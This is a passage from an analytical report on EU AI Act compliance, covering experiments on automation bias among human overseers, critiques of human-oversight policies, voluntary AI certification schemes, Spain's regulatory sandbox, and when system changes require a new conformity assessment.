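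Article 26 relies on training to counter automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

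The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But an assessor shouldn't accept a training certificate as proof that an overseer will resist automation bias.

Changing the software may help more. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors saw recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The light would also presumably be green whenever all three models shared the mistake. Still, a provider can build such a warning into its product, and an assessor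 can compare overseers' results with and without it before the product goes on sale.

Explanations are a less reliable aid to oversight. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

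Some results are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with and without an AI model. The model's help made their answers less accurate in only 0.6% of observations, and improved them more often. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because people have few chances to accept a wrong answer from a model that is rarely wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites another trial, in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Reviewers of a good system may therefore make few mistakes overall, even if many of those mistakes come from following the system.

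### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The most relevant experiment on discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI tools to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version used neither gender nor nationality. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants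 had performed. Of the professionals, 477 had advice from the generic AI, 474 had advice from the fair one and 460 had no AI advice. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Nevertheless, the generic AI's advice made them less likely to pick Italians.

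The effect on gender is less certain. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that with the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women instead. But a detailed chapter of the longer report says only that the AI reduced the existing discrimination against men.

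The professionals' choices were no more profitable with AI than without it. Lenders with the generic AI got back 109.8 units for every 100 they lent, against 109.1 for lenders without AI. Following the AI's recommendations would have returned 119.8. That figure may exaggerate the AI's advantage, since the researchers had trained the AI on the same applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Article 14 doesn't mention algorithm aversion, but it can do as much damage as automation bias. The professionals rejected most of what was useful in the advice but still adopted some of its prejudice. In later interviews, some put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

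Other people may trust AI systems more. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment mirrored the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when they began with a test meant to reveal subconscious prejudice. An assessor therefore can't assume whether overseers will trust a system too much or too little.

Overseers who review one case at a time are also badly placed to notice discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a system that selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men for interview. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which may count as unfair under the provider's own definition, yet each of the seven selections could look reasonable. It is also unclear whether the overseer must accept that definition. If not, nobody can establish that automation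 bias led an overseer to let the result stand. Gaube and colleagues recommend a second layer of oversight, in which somebody monitors results over days or weeks. A test of whether overseers notice discrimination should show them such totals, because they can't see the pattern in individual cases.

### Green's critique and the replies

Requiring human oversight could do harm if overseers are unreliable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can defend a bad tool by pointing to the person who checks it.

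For example, a welfare office might buy software that wrongly accuses many families of fraud. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker approves every accusation. When an innocent family loses its benefits, the office and the software company blame the caseworker, who had 80 files to read that day. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn against making overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

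Green doubts that better explanations or training would solve this and proposes to shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Green's account of the evidence may be too bleak. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as mixed and proposes that effective oversight requires overseers to have enough power over the system, enough information, enough self-control and the right intentions. An article in *The Parliament Magazine* notes that British child-welfare experts have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds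 and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 is only one of seven requirements, so an overseer doesn't excuse an inaccurate system. They are right about the law, but in practice a provider may count oversight among the measures that reduce risk when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could then justify a higher error rate by assuming that loan officers will catch most of the errors. If nobody tests that assumption, the overseer legitimises the system much as Green describes.

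The Parliament Magazine article therefore argues that the Act should make tests of human oversight mandatory. This is the most convincing reply, though it accepts much of Green's case, since Green also demands evidence. The proposal leaves out the public review, which matters more for a welfare office than for a bank because people can't take a benefits claim elsewhere.

### Evidence a scheme could require

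The Act itself doesn't prescribe an experiment. A certification scheme, meaning the rules for one kind of certificate, could still demand one. For a system such as the loan tool, it could reasonably ask for:

1. a record of the inspection, including how many steps an override takes and what happened when the assessor pressed the stop button;
2. the results of an experiment with planted errors, with both rates, the number of overseers and cases, and the results of a group that worked without the system;
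3. a calculation of how many wrong decisions would remain with and without the overseer, at the error rate expected in use and with the harm of each kind of mistake set in advance;
4. the conditions of the experiment, such as training and time per case, printed on the certificate as limits to its scope.

There is no agreed pass mark for human oversight, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". But a certification scheme could at least require the overseer to do more good than harm. Neither loan officer meets that requirement if all mistakes count equally.

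A provider that fails can't remove the overseer, because Article 14 requires one, but it can change what happens after an objection. Suppose the tool's decision changes only if two officers separately reject it, and their mistakes are independent. Two eager officers would then leave 56 wrong decisions instead of 200. Two reluctant officers would leave about 46, slightly fewer than the tool alone.

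The fourth item would specify which conditions the bank has to reproduce, but somebody still has to check that it does. Airports check their screeners with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice. A bank could similarly mix a few invented applications into each officer's work, provided they never affect a real customer, and compare the results with those on the certificate. Its records of real overrides would also help, but they can't replace the invented cases because they omit errors that nobody noticed.

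## Voluntary certification schemes and what their trials found

Since about 2019, universities, standards bodies and companies have been designing certification schemes for AI. None replaces the procedures in Article 43 of the EU AI Act, so providers mostly use them to prepare for the legal assessment or to reassure customers.

### What a scheme has to specify

The designers of a scheme have to settle six matters before anyone can apply. For the loan tool, the rules might be:

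- **Object:** The certificate covers version 3.1 of the tool when a bank uses it for consumer loans. It does not cover the company or its other products.
- **Criteria:** With an officer in charge, fewer decisions must be wrong than if the tool decided alone.
- **Evidence:** The certifier runs an experiment with planted errors and keeps the results.
- **Decision rule:** Somebody who did not run the experiment refuses the certificate if the tool fails any criterion.
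- **Surveillance:** The certifier repeats part of the experiment every year and withdraws the certificate if the tool fails.
- **Mark:** The provider may print a logo next to the tool's name and version, and a public register shows whether the certificate is still valid.

A certification scheme's decision rule is much harder to write than its criteria. Standards and research papers already contain hundreds of criteria, whereas a decision rule must set in advance which results are bad enough to refuse a paying customer a certificate. A document with criteria and evidence but no decision rule can still be a good assessment method, but nobody can be certified under it.

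### CertAInty's objectives and means of compliance

CertAInty is a scheme by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and CertX, a Swiss certification company. Its designers reviewed 38 documents, including international standards, EU legislation and the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning, to derive objectives for applicants. For each objective, they listed means of compliance, which can be a process to follow, a document to write or a technical method to apply.

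In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues give the example of an objective to define performance metrics for the system. To achieve it, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, justifies the choice, and states the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data. The developer or the certifier can then run the tests and compare the results with those expectations.

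At the time of their paper, the scheme contained:

| Topic | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| **Total** | **139** | **260** |

There are almost three means of compliance per objective for reliability, but barely more than one for human oversight. Forster and colleagues explain that assessing oversight is hard to automate because it depends on how people interact with a system, and that there are no established methods and metrics.

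The scheme classifies systems by how much people are involved. The classes range from assistants that leave every decision to a person to systems that run alone even in unexpected situations. A high-risk system that runs alone in this way could hardly satisfy Article 14, which requires human oversight.

The designers split traceability between two headings, transparency, which includes reproducing results, and human oversight, which includes tracing how the AI reached a decision. They had not yet added fairness, data protection or data governance, so a tool that ranks job applicants could have met all 139 objectives without anyone checking whether it disadvantaged parents.

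### A skin-lesion classifier as a worked example

In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (2024), Denzel, Brunner and colleagues applied a few of the objectives to a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, such as melanomas. They built the model themselves from a public collection of 25,331 images.

For transparency, an applicant first has to decide who needs explanations. The researchers chose doctors, who want to know why the model classified a particular lesion as malignant, and the developer, who also needs to understand the model's general behaviour. They then selected a method for each purpose. To explain the classification of individual lesions, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the result. For one melanoma, the SHAP values seemed to match what doctors look for, such as an irregular border.

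One plausible picture is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, and the researchers do not report testing what happens when the highlighted regions are removed. For the developer, they used a method that shows which patterns a model responds to most strongly. Its pictures looked different for a well-trained model and a badly configured one, so they at least depend on what the model has learned.

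For reliability, the applicant has to define the conditions in which the system should work and test it across them. The researchers chose electronic noise in the camera and changes in brightness. They simulated each disturbance 1,000 times on every test image and measured accuracy and the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy:

| Disturbance | Mean accuracy, with 95% interval | Expected calibration error |
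|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 71.3% ± 13 points | 10 points |
| Strong noise | 69.7% ± 21 points | 16 points |
| Mild change in brightness | 72.6% ± 7 points | 9 points |
| Stronger change in brightness | 71.1% ± 15 points | 14 points |
| Both, mild | 69.1% ± 29 points | 18 points |
| Both, stronger | 67.5% ± 35 points | 21 points |

Accuracy differs by only about five points between the best and worst rows, but the calibration error more than doubles. If a doctor relied on the model's confidence, a poor photograph would mislead them much more than the accuracy figures suggest. This is a good reason to require several metrics, as the scheme does.

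The last interval in the example extends above 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy, so the intervals are rough at best. The researchers expected brightness to change by up to 0.3 on their scale, but the published results stop at 0.2. They report overall accuracy but not how many melanomas the model missed, which patients would most want to know.

Denzel and colleagues set no target for accuracy, so the model neither passed nor failed. They meant to illustrate the workflow, not to build the best possible classifier. But without a decision rule, the example can't show whether the scheme would ever keep a bad system off the market.

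The researchers also tested their methods on systems from unnamed industrial partners. Forster and colleagues list skin-lesion classification and the detection of vehicles on construction sites as use cases, and a later poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues in *certAInty* adds autonomous driving. Neither source gives measurements for these cases or mentions a certificate that CertX has issued under the scheme.

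### How CertAInty keeps track of requirements

With 260 means of compliance, an assessor can easily lose track of what is finished and which evidence belongs to which requirement. The CertAInty team manages them in Jira, a commercial program that software companies use to track tasks. The workflow is roughly this:

1. The certifier maintains a master project. Each objective is an entry, with its means of compliance as sub-entries. An entry shows the stage of the system's life it concerns, the risk level, the source documents and whether somebody has approved it.
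2. The applicant assesses how risky its system is under the AI Act, and the certifier checks this. The risk level determines how strict the evaluation will be.
3. The certifier copies the master project for the applicant and adapts it to the system.
4. The certifier assesses the system against each means of compliance. Links between entries show dependencies. For instance, nobody can sensibly approve an accuracy test before the applicant has defined the metric.
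5. The completed project supports the decision to issue a certificate.

Jira keeps a history of every change, so a later auditor can see who approved what and when. But an approval only records someone's judgement, so if an assessor approves a poor justification for a metric, Jira will record that mistake as an approved entry.

The team also built an automated test pipeline. When a developer changes the model's code or data, the pipeline retrains the model, repeats the tests and stores the results with the versions of the code, data and settings. These records link each test report to a model version, which an investigator needs when somebody disputes a result. A developer can run the pipeline continuously, or a certifier can use it to test a client's model.

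### The Fraunhofer catalogue and an interactive film

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published its AI assessment catalogue in 2021, while legislators were negotiating the AI Act. It works like a detailed questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor gathers evidence on each criterion and uses it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

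*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes a trial of the catalogue on the software behind RIOT, an art installation. A visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face. The software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film continues accordingly. The paper treats the software as high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition.

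In earlier work, the team had assessed the original software and found shortcomings that nobody could fix because its developers had abandoned it. For the new trial, the researchers rebuilt and improved the model, then assessed it again, but only for reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried a medium risk, but the team lacked the time to assess them, so the trial produced no findings on transparency or human control.

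The rebuilt model classified about 54% of the validation images correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. In further tests, its average confidence was only 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probabilities over the four emotions, was 1.38. The maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the model rated all four emotions as almost equally likely and picked the one slightly ahead. This had gone unnoticed in the documentation, which reported mainly accuracy.

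They then added a third set of photographs, used a larger model, and created altered copies of the images to simulate poor light, headscarves and other difficulties. They also labelled the pictures by gender, race and age group to compare results. After these changes, accuracy rose to 68.2% and average confidence to 78.7%. The accuracy figures before and after the changes come from different sets of images, so the improvement is approximate.

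The new model's higher confidence, which Autischer and colleagues count as a success, may be too high. If both figures come from the same test images, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10.5 points, and its expected calibration error must be at least that large. The old model's confidence was much too low. Overconfidence hardly matters in an art installation, but it could be more dangerous than underconfidence in a tool that helped doctors recognise pain.

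The new model passed on both dimensions. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, and the authors considered the differences between groups acceptable: 3.6 percentage points between women and men, and 7.9 points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. But accuracy was only 45.6% for people over 70 and 54.9% for blurred images, so the model would have failed if the minimum had applied to each group and condition separately.

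The developers accepted the result for older people because they could find no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. This is reasonable for an art installation, but the developers were judging their own model. An outside assessor might have refused the certificate, or at least limited its scope to visitors under 70.

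### Why passing falls short of the AI Act

Autischer and colleagues give two main reasons why their result does not establish compliance. First, the harmonised standards that would give a presumption of conformity were not ready, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is not one of them. Second, completing the catalogue is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. The provider would still need a quality management system, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, the provider would also need a notified body, whatever its catalogue result. It would also have to check that the intended use is legal, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons.

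The trial is better evidence of the catalogue's value during development. While answering the catalogue's questions, the team discovered that it had no data on how well the model worked for different groups, and it produced much of the documentation while fixing this. A company that started a year before its legal assessment could use the same questions to find problems while it still had time to retrain the model. The questions would be less useful for an old model that nobody can change, because the company could identify a problem but not retrain the model to fix it.

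### capAI and other early schemes

Several schemes date from before the final AI Act, and a buyer may still come across their marks or methods.

In 2022, Luciano Floridi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published capAI, a procedure for assessing AI systems against the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. A company reviews its system internally at each stage from design to retirement, then writes a summary sheet for the EU database. It can also publish a scorecard on the system's purpose, values, data and governance. capAI is a self-assessment method, so companies do not receive a certificate. Legislators later changed much of the proposal, so a provider using capAI today would have to check every step against the current text.

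IEEE CertifAIEd certifies AI products against criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. One of the first certificates went to Vienna's municipal utilities company for software that sorts customers' emails. By 2025 IEEE was also certifying individual professionals under the same name, so buyers have to check whether a certificate covers a product or a person.

The French national testing laboratory, LNE, introduced a certification for AI in 2021. It covers a company's processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI rather than a particular system, so it is closer to ISO 9001 than its name suggests. Denzel and colleagues thought the IEEE, LNE and Fraunhofer programmes were detailed on processes but rather vague about how to evaluate a system with concrete technical methods. This was one of their reasons for designing CertAInty.

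In Germany, an industry association introduced a quality seal in 2019 that relied on companies' own commitments to ethical principles. The engineering association VDE followed in 2022 with a specification for a label that grades products on transparency, fairness and other criteria, like the energy label on a refrigerator. The label has no pass mark, so a product with poor grades can carry it if it displays them. A later federal project, MISSION KI, developed a voluntary quality standard mainly for AI below the high-risk threshold.

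It is unclear how many certificates IEEE and LNE have issued and how widely companies use the German labels. A buyer who is offered a product with one of these marks should ask the issuer whether the certificate exists, what it covers and whether it is still valid.

### How many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation, is still used for certification, but no reliable count of certificates is available. The main international survey of management-system certificates, as summarised in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001.

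ISMS.online put the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 500 in early 2026, and NovelVista put it at about 350 for the same year. Neither explains its method. Both companies sell related services, and a low number helps to sell certification as a way to get ahead of competitors. A figure in the hundreds is still plausible. For comparison, the 2024 survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

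The number of certifiers is growing. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies have both accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. Lagonsin (2026) reported in September that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers. Buyers can look up many accredited management-system certificates in CertSearch, a register that IAF (2025) promoted for checking suppliers.

Even a large company's certificate can cover only a few of its services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including one that transcribes speech. Customers using its face-recognition service could not have relied on the certificate. At the first surveillance audit a year later, auditors reported no faults in the management system.

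### Spain's sandbox and its guides

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a company as it develops and tests a product, and advises the company on the law. British financial regulators introduced the idea in 2016. Spain was the first EU country to try it for the AI Act, beginning with a royal decree in November 2023.

The Spanish government invited applications in December 2024 and selected 12 high-risk systems. AESIA counted 41 proposals, while the responsible ministry later counted 44. Work started in April 2025, and 40 independent experts helped from June. The systems came from six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products.

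The companies first received training and advice, then adapted their systems, and finally went through a simulated conformity assessment. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), these simulations covered data traceability, human oversight, robustness, demographic bias and error rates. The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026 with diplomas for 11 systems, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. The announcement gives no test results, so it doesn't show how many systems would have failed at the start or what the companies had to change.

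The sandbox's most useful product for those outside it is a set of 16 guides, which AESIA published in December 2025. Two introduce the Act with invented examples, and 13 explain specific duties, including human oversight (guide 6), transparency (guide 8) and records (guide 12). The last explains how to use a set of checklists. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), which compiled the guides in English, describes the checklists as a way to measure compliance, find gaps and plan how to close them.

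The guides are free, cover nearly all of a provider's duties and draw on companies' experience. For a small firm, they are probably a better starting point than any of the private schemes. But they are not binding, and following them gives no presumption of conformity. The December 2025 versions also predate the Omnibus, so a provider should check whether AESIA has updated a guide before relying on it for deadlines or machinery.

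### What sandbox evidence counts for later

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company that completes a sandbox can receive written proof of its activities and an exit report of its results and lessons. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, emphasises that documents from a regulatory sandbox do not create a presumption of conformity. Under the Commission's draft rules for sandboxes, the documents also do not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*.

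If the attendance system has been through a sandbox, where the authority watched a test on 5,000 photographs, a notified body could accept that test and spend its time on something else. It would still have to read the technical documentation, and it could still refuse the certificate. No notified body assesses a recruitment tool, so there is no outside assessment for a sandbox to speed up. The provider can still reuse its sandbox test in its own file, and the exit report might make a later inspector less suspicious.

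It is also uncertain whether the 11 Spanish systems can rely on Article 57 at all. The sandbox rules applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), seven weeks after the Spanish pilot ended under its own decree. AESIA tells participants in its guide that they may use their sandbox documents as evidence, and a sensible authority would surely read them whether or not Article 57 applies.

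Some scholars want to give systems that complete a regulatory sandbox a presumption of conformity, which would save companies from repeating work. Ahern reports this proposal along with a concern, known from financial sandboxes, that participation can create a false impression of safety. The concern seems more serious than the repeated work, because an authority that has advised a company for a year may find it hard to conclude that the product isn't good enough. AESIA supported the Spanish pilot and, as a market surveillance authority, may later have to inspect the same systems.

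A presumption of conformity would also make differences between countries matter more. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that providers might seek out a less strict sandbox. At present they would gain little from this, because the exit report only supports their case for compliance. If the report settled the question, the most lenient authority in the EU could effectively set the standard for everyone.

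### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Object | Assessor | Transparency, traceability and oversight | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertAInty | AI system | Certifier | Objectives for transparency and oversight, with traceability divided between them | None |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | AI system | Provider or an outsider | Transparency and human control are two of six dimensions, but the 2026 trial covered neither | None |
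| capAI | AI system and its development | Provider | Internal review at each stage of the system's life | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | AI product (a separate certificate covers individuals) | Assessor authorised by IEEE | Criteria for transparency and accountability | None |
| LNE certification | Company's processes for AI | LNE | Only through the company's procedures | None |
| VDE label | AI product | Provider or an outsider | Grades, including one for transparency | None |
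| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Organisation's management system | Certifier, ideally accredited | Procedures for informing users, keeping logs and using AI responsibly | None |
| Spanish sandbox | High-risk AI system | Provider, with advisers and authorities | Simulated assessments of data traceability and oversight, and a guide to each of the three topics | Supporting evidence at most |

One kind of voluntary certificate does have a legal effect. Under Article 42, a system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them and once the scheme is referenced in the Official Journal. The presumption does not extend to accuracy, transparency or oversight.

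### What a mark is worth to a buyer

Providers of loan tools don't have to carry out a conformity assessment until December 2027, so until then a voluntary certificate may be the only outside evidence available to a bank that wants to buy one. Even after that date, providers will assess their own loan tools under internal control. If an independent certifier has tested a tool with real loan officers, the bank will have evidence that the CE marking could not provide.

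This argument applies only to certificates that cover the AI system. Among the schemes in the table, ISO/IEC 42001 has the clearest evidence of current use, but its certificate covers the organisation.

Marketing can also suggest that ISO/IEC 42001 certification has legal weight. ISMS.online tells customers that providers can use harmonised standards to demonstrate conformity and that "ISO 42001 is the leading candidate", but the Commission requested a different standard, EN 18286. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and is seeking designation as a notified body so that it can offer both services together. This is legal and may be convenient, but a purchasing department could then receive two certificates with the same logo, only one of which results from a legally required assessment.

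EU law prohibits markings that could mislead people about the meaning of the CE marking, but it allows other marks beside it. A logo reading "AI Act compliant" on a system that had only passed a private audit would probably break this rule. A logo reading "Trustworthy AI" probably wouldn't, though many buyers would also take it to mean that the system complies with the Act. The history of online privacy seals suggests that providers with weak products have the most to gain from this confusion.

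A careful buyer can avoid most of the problem by asking for the report behind the mark and looking for the six parts of a scheme. A buyer of the emotion-recognition software would quickly learn from the report, but not from the mark, that the builders assessed their own model on two of six dimensions and that it performed badly for people over 70.

Certifiers could also state on every certificate that it is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act. This would cost nothing, but it would make the certificate harder to sell, so most will probably do it only if accreditation bodies or large customers insist.

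## What happens to a certificate when the system changes

A buyer who has the report behind a certificate should also check the report's date, because an assessment covers only the system as it was when assessed. The provider may have retrained the model since then, or a supplier may have replaced a component, perhaps without telling anyone. The data the system receives may have drifted even if the software stayed the same. Deployers also find new uses for a system. For example, a hospital that bought a tool for sorting emergency patients might start using it to decide who stays overnight.

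### The test for a substantial modification

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system reached the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements in Section 2 or alter the intended purpose.

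It can be hard to tell whether a change affects compliance. The definition covers changes that do affect it, but recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. A provider that switches operating systems usually can't know the effect until it repeats its tests. If the results are as good as before, the provider should keep them. It has a defensible case for skipping a new assessment, since the articles are binding and the recitals only help to interpret them.

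The definition of a substantial modification doesn't specify who makes the change, so a supplier's update can count as one. A deployer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

If a notified body has certified the system, the provider must inform that body of any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

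### Retraining with and without a plan

Suppose the provider of the attendance system describes a retraining plan in its technical documentation. Every three months, it will retrain the same model on new photographs from customers' entrances. It will release the new version only if the share of employees the system fails to recognise is at most 2% overall and at most 3% in any group by age, sex or skin colour. In March, the share is 1.6% overall, and the highest in any group is 2.4%. The provider releases the new version without a new assessment because the documented plan covers this change.

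In June a food manufacturer asks for a version that recognises workers in face masks. The provider adds masked faces to the training data and lets the system accept a match on the eyes and forehead alone. The plan doesn't cover these changes, and tests show that the system now confuses colleagues more often, so one worker could clock in for another. The new version is a substantial modification, even though it took less work than the March update.

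For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description, including how the provider will keep the system compliant. A plan that says only "We will retrain the model when necessary" wouldn't qualify. But the Act does not limit how broad a plan can be, and providers have an incentive to write broad ones because they exempt more changes.

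An assessor should check which earlier version each new version must be compared with. If a plan allows the error rate to rise by 0.2 percentage points with each update, a system certified at 1% could reach 3% after ten updates without breaking the plan. Comparing every new version with the certified one prevents this.

### When an updated system stops being the same system

Philosophers have long asked how much a thing can change before it becomes a different thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies this question to the AI Act, using the case of a hospital AI system that gives emergency patients high or low priority.

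An outbreak of a respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developers expected. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to different age groups, and adds a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

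Ferrario identifies an AI system by its function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its trustworthiness level. The profile is the set of commitments the system should meet, such as those on accuracy, fairness and explanations, and the level is how well it meets them overall. It remains the same system only while all three stay the same. In the hospital, the fairness constraints and explanations changed the profile, so the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned these changes. Stable accuracy is not enough to make it the same system, because accuracy is only one of the commitments.

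The Act works in much the same way, according to Ferrario. The first assessment fixes the purpose and the requirements, the provider monitors whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification legally creates a new system. This seems workable for deliberate changes, but it fits drift badly. If the provider had left the model alone during the outbreak, the system might have become much worse at assessing older patients without any "change to an AI system" under Article 3(23). The provider would still have had to correct the system if it no longer met the requirements, but the correction might have counted as a substantial modification. A provider without a retraining plan therefore has a reason to delay corrections.

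Ferrario would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into a single score with a few broad levels. Small fluctuations would not matter, but a drop to a lower level should prompt the provider to consider a new assessment. This could be a useful warning signal, but it is less suitable as a legal test, because a system has to meet every requirement in Section 2, and better accuracy can't make up for a broken stop button. Ferrario also accepts that the score's weights would depend on the designer and the context.

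A clearer gap in the Act is that it has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same system. In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the system to twelve healthcare institutions. If each copy learns from local patients, there may soon be twelve different systems under one name. After an accident at one hospital, it may then be unclear whether the provider also has to correct the other eleven.

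### How long a certificate lasts

Article 44 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the European Union's original AI Act, limits certificates to four years for systems in Annex III and five years for those in Annex I. The notified body can renew a certificate after reassessing the system. If the attendance system were updated every three months, it would go through 16 new versions before its first four-year certificate expired.

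The notified body carries out periodic audits under point 5 of Annex VII. The provider must give it access to the premises where staff design, develop and test the system. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits, so a body could visit every year or only once while a certificate is valid.

If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline that the body sets. The provider can appeal the decision. If the notified body loses its designation, its properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided a national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes over.

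None of this exists under internal control, which produces a declaration without an expiry date:

| | Annex VII (biometrics) | Internal control | AI in Annex I, Section A products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | After four years at most | None | After five years at most, if a notified body issues a certificate |
| Who decides whether a change requires a new assessment | Notified body | Provider | Depends on the product law |
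| Routine outside audits | By the notified body | None | By the notified body, if one is involved |
| Who can stop sales | Authorities; the notified body can also withdraw the certificate | Authorities | Authorities; the notified body can also withdraw any certificate |

Under internal control, the provider must still keep its declaration up to date. The market surveillance authority can investigate at any time, but it probably won't notice one tool among thousands without a complaint or an incident.

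### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, to establish whether the system still meets the requirements. The provider describes how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The Commission was originally due to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Making the template voluntary also makes plans harder to compare, whereas Ferrario had called for standardised reports that authorities could compare across providers and over time.

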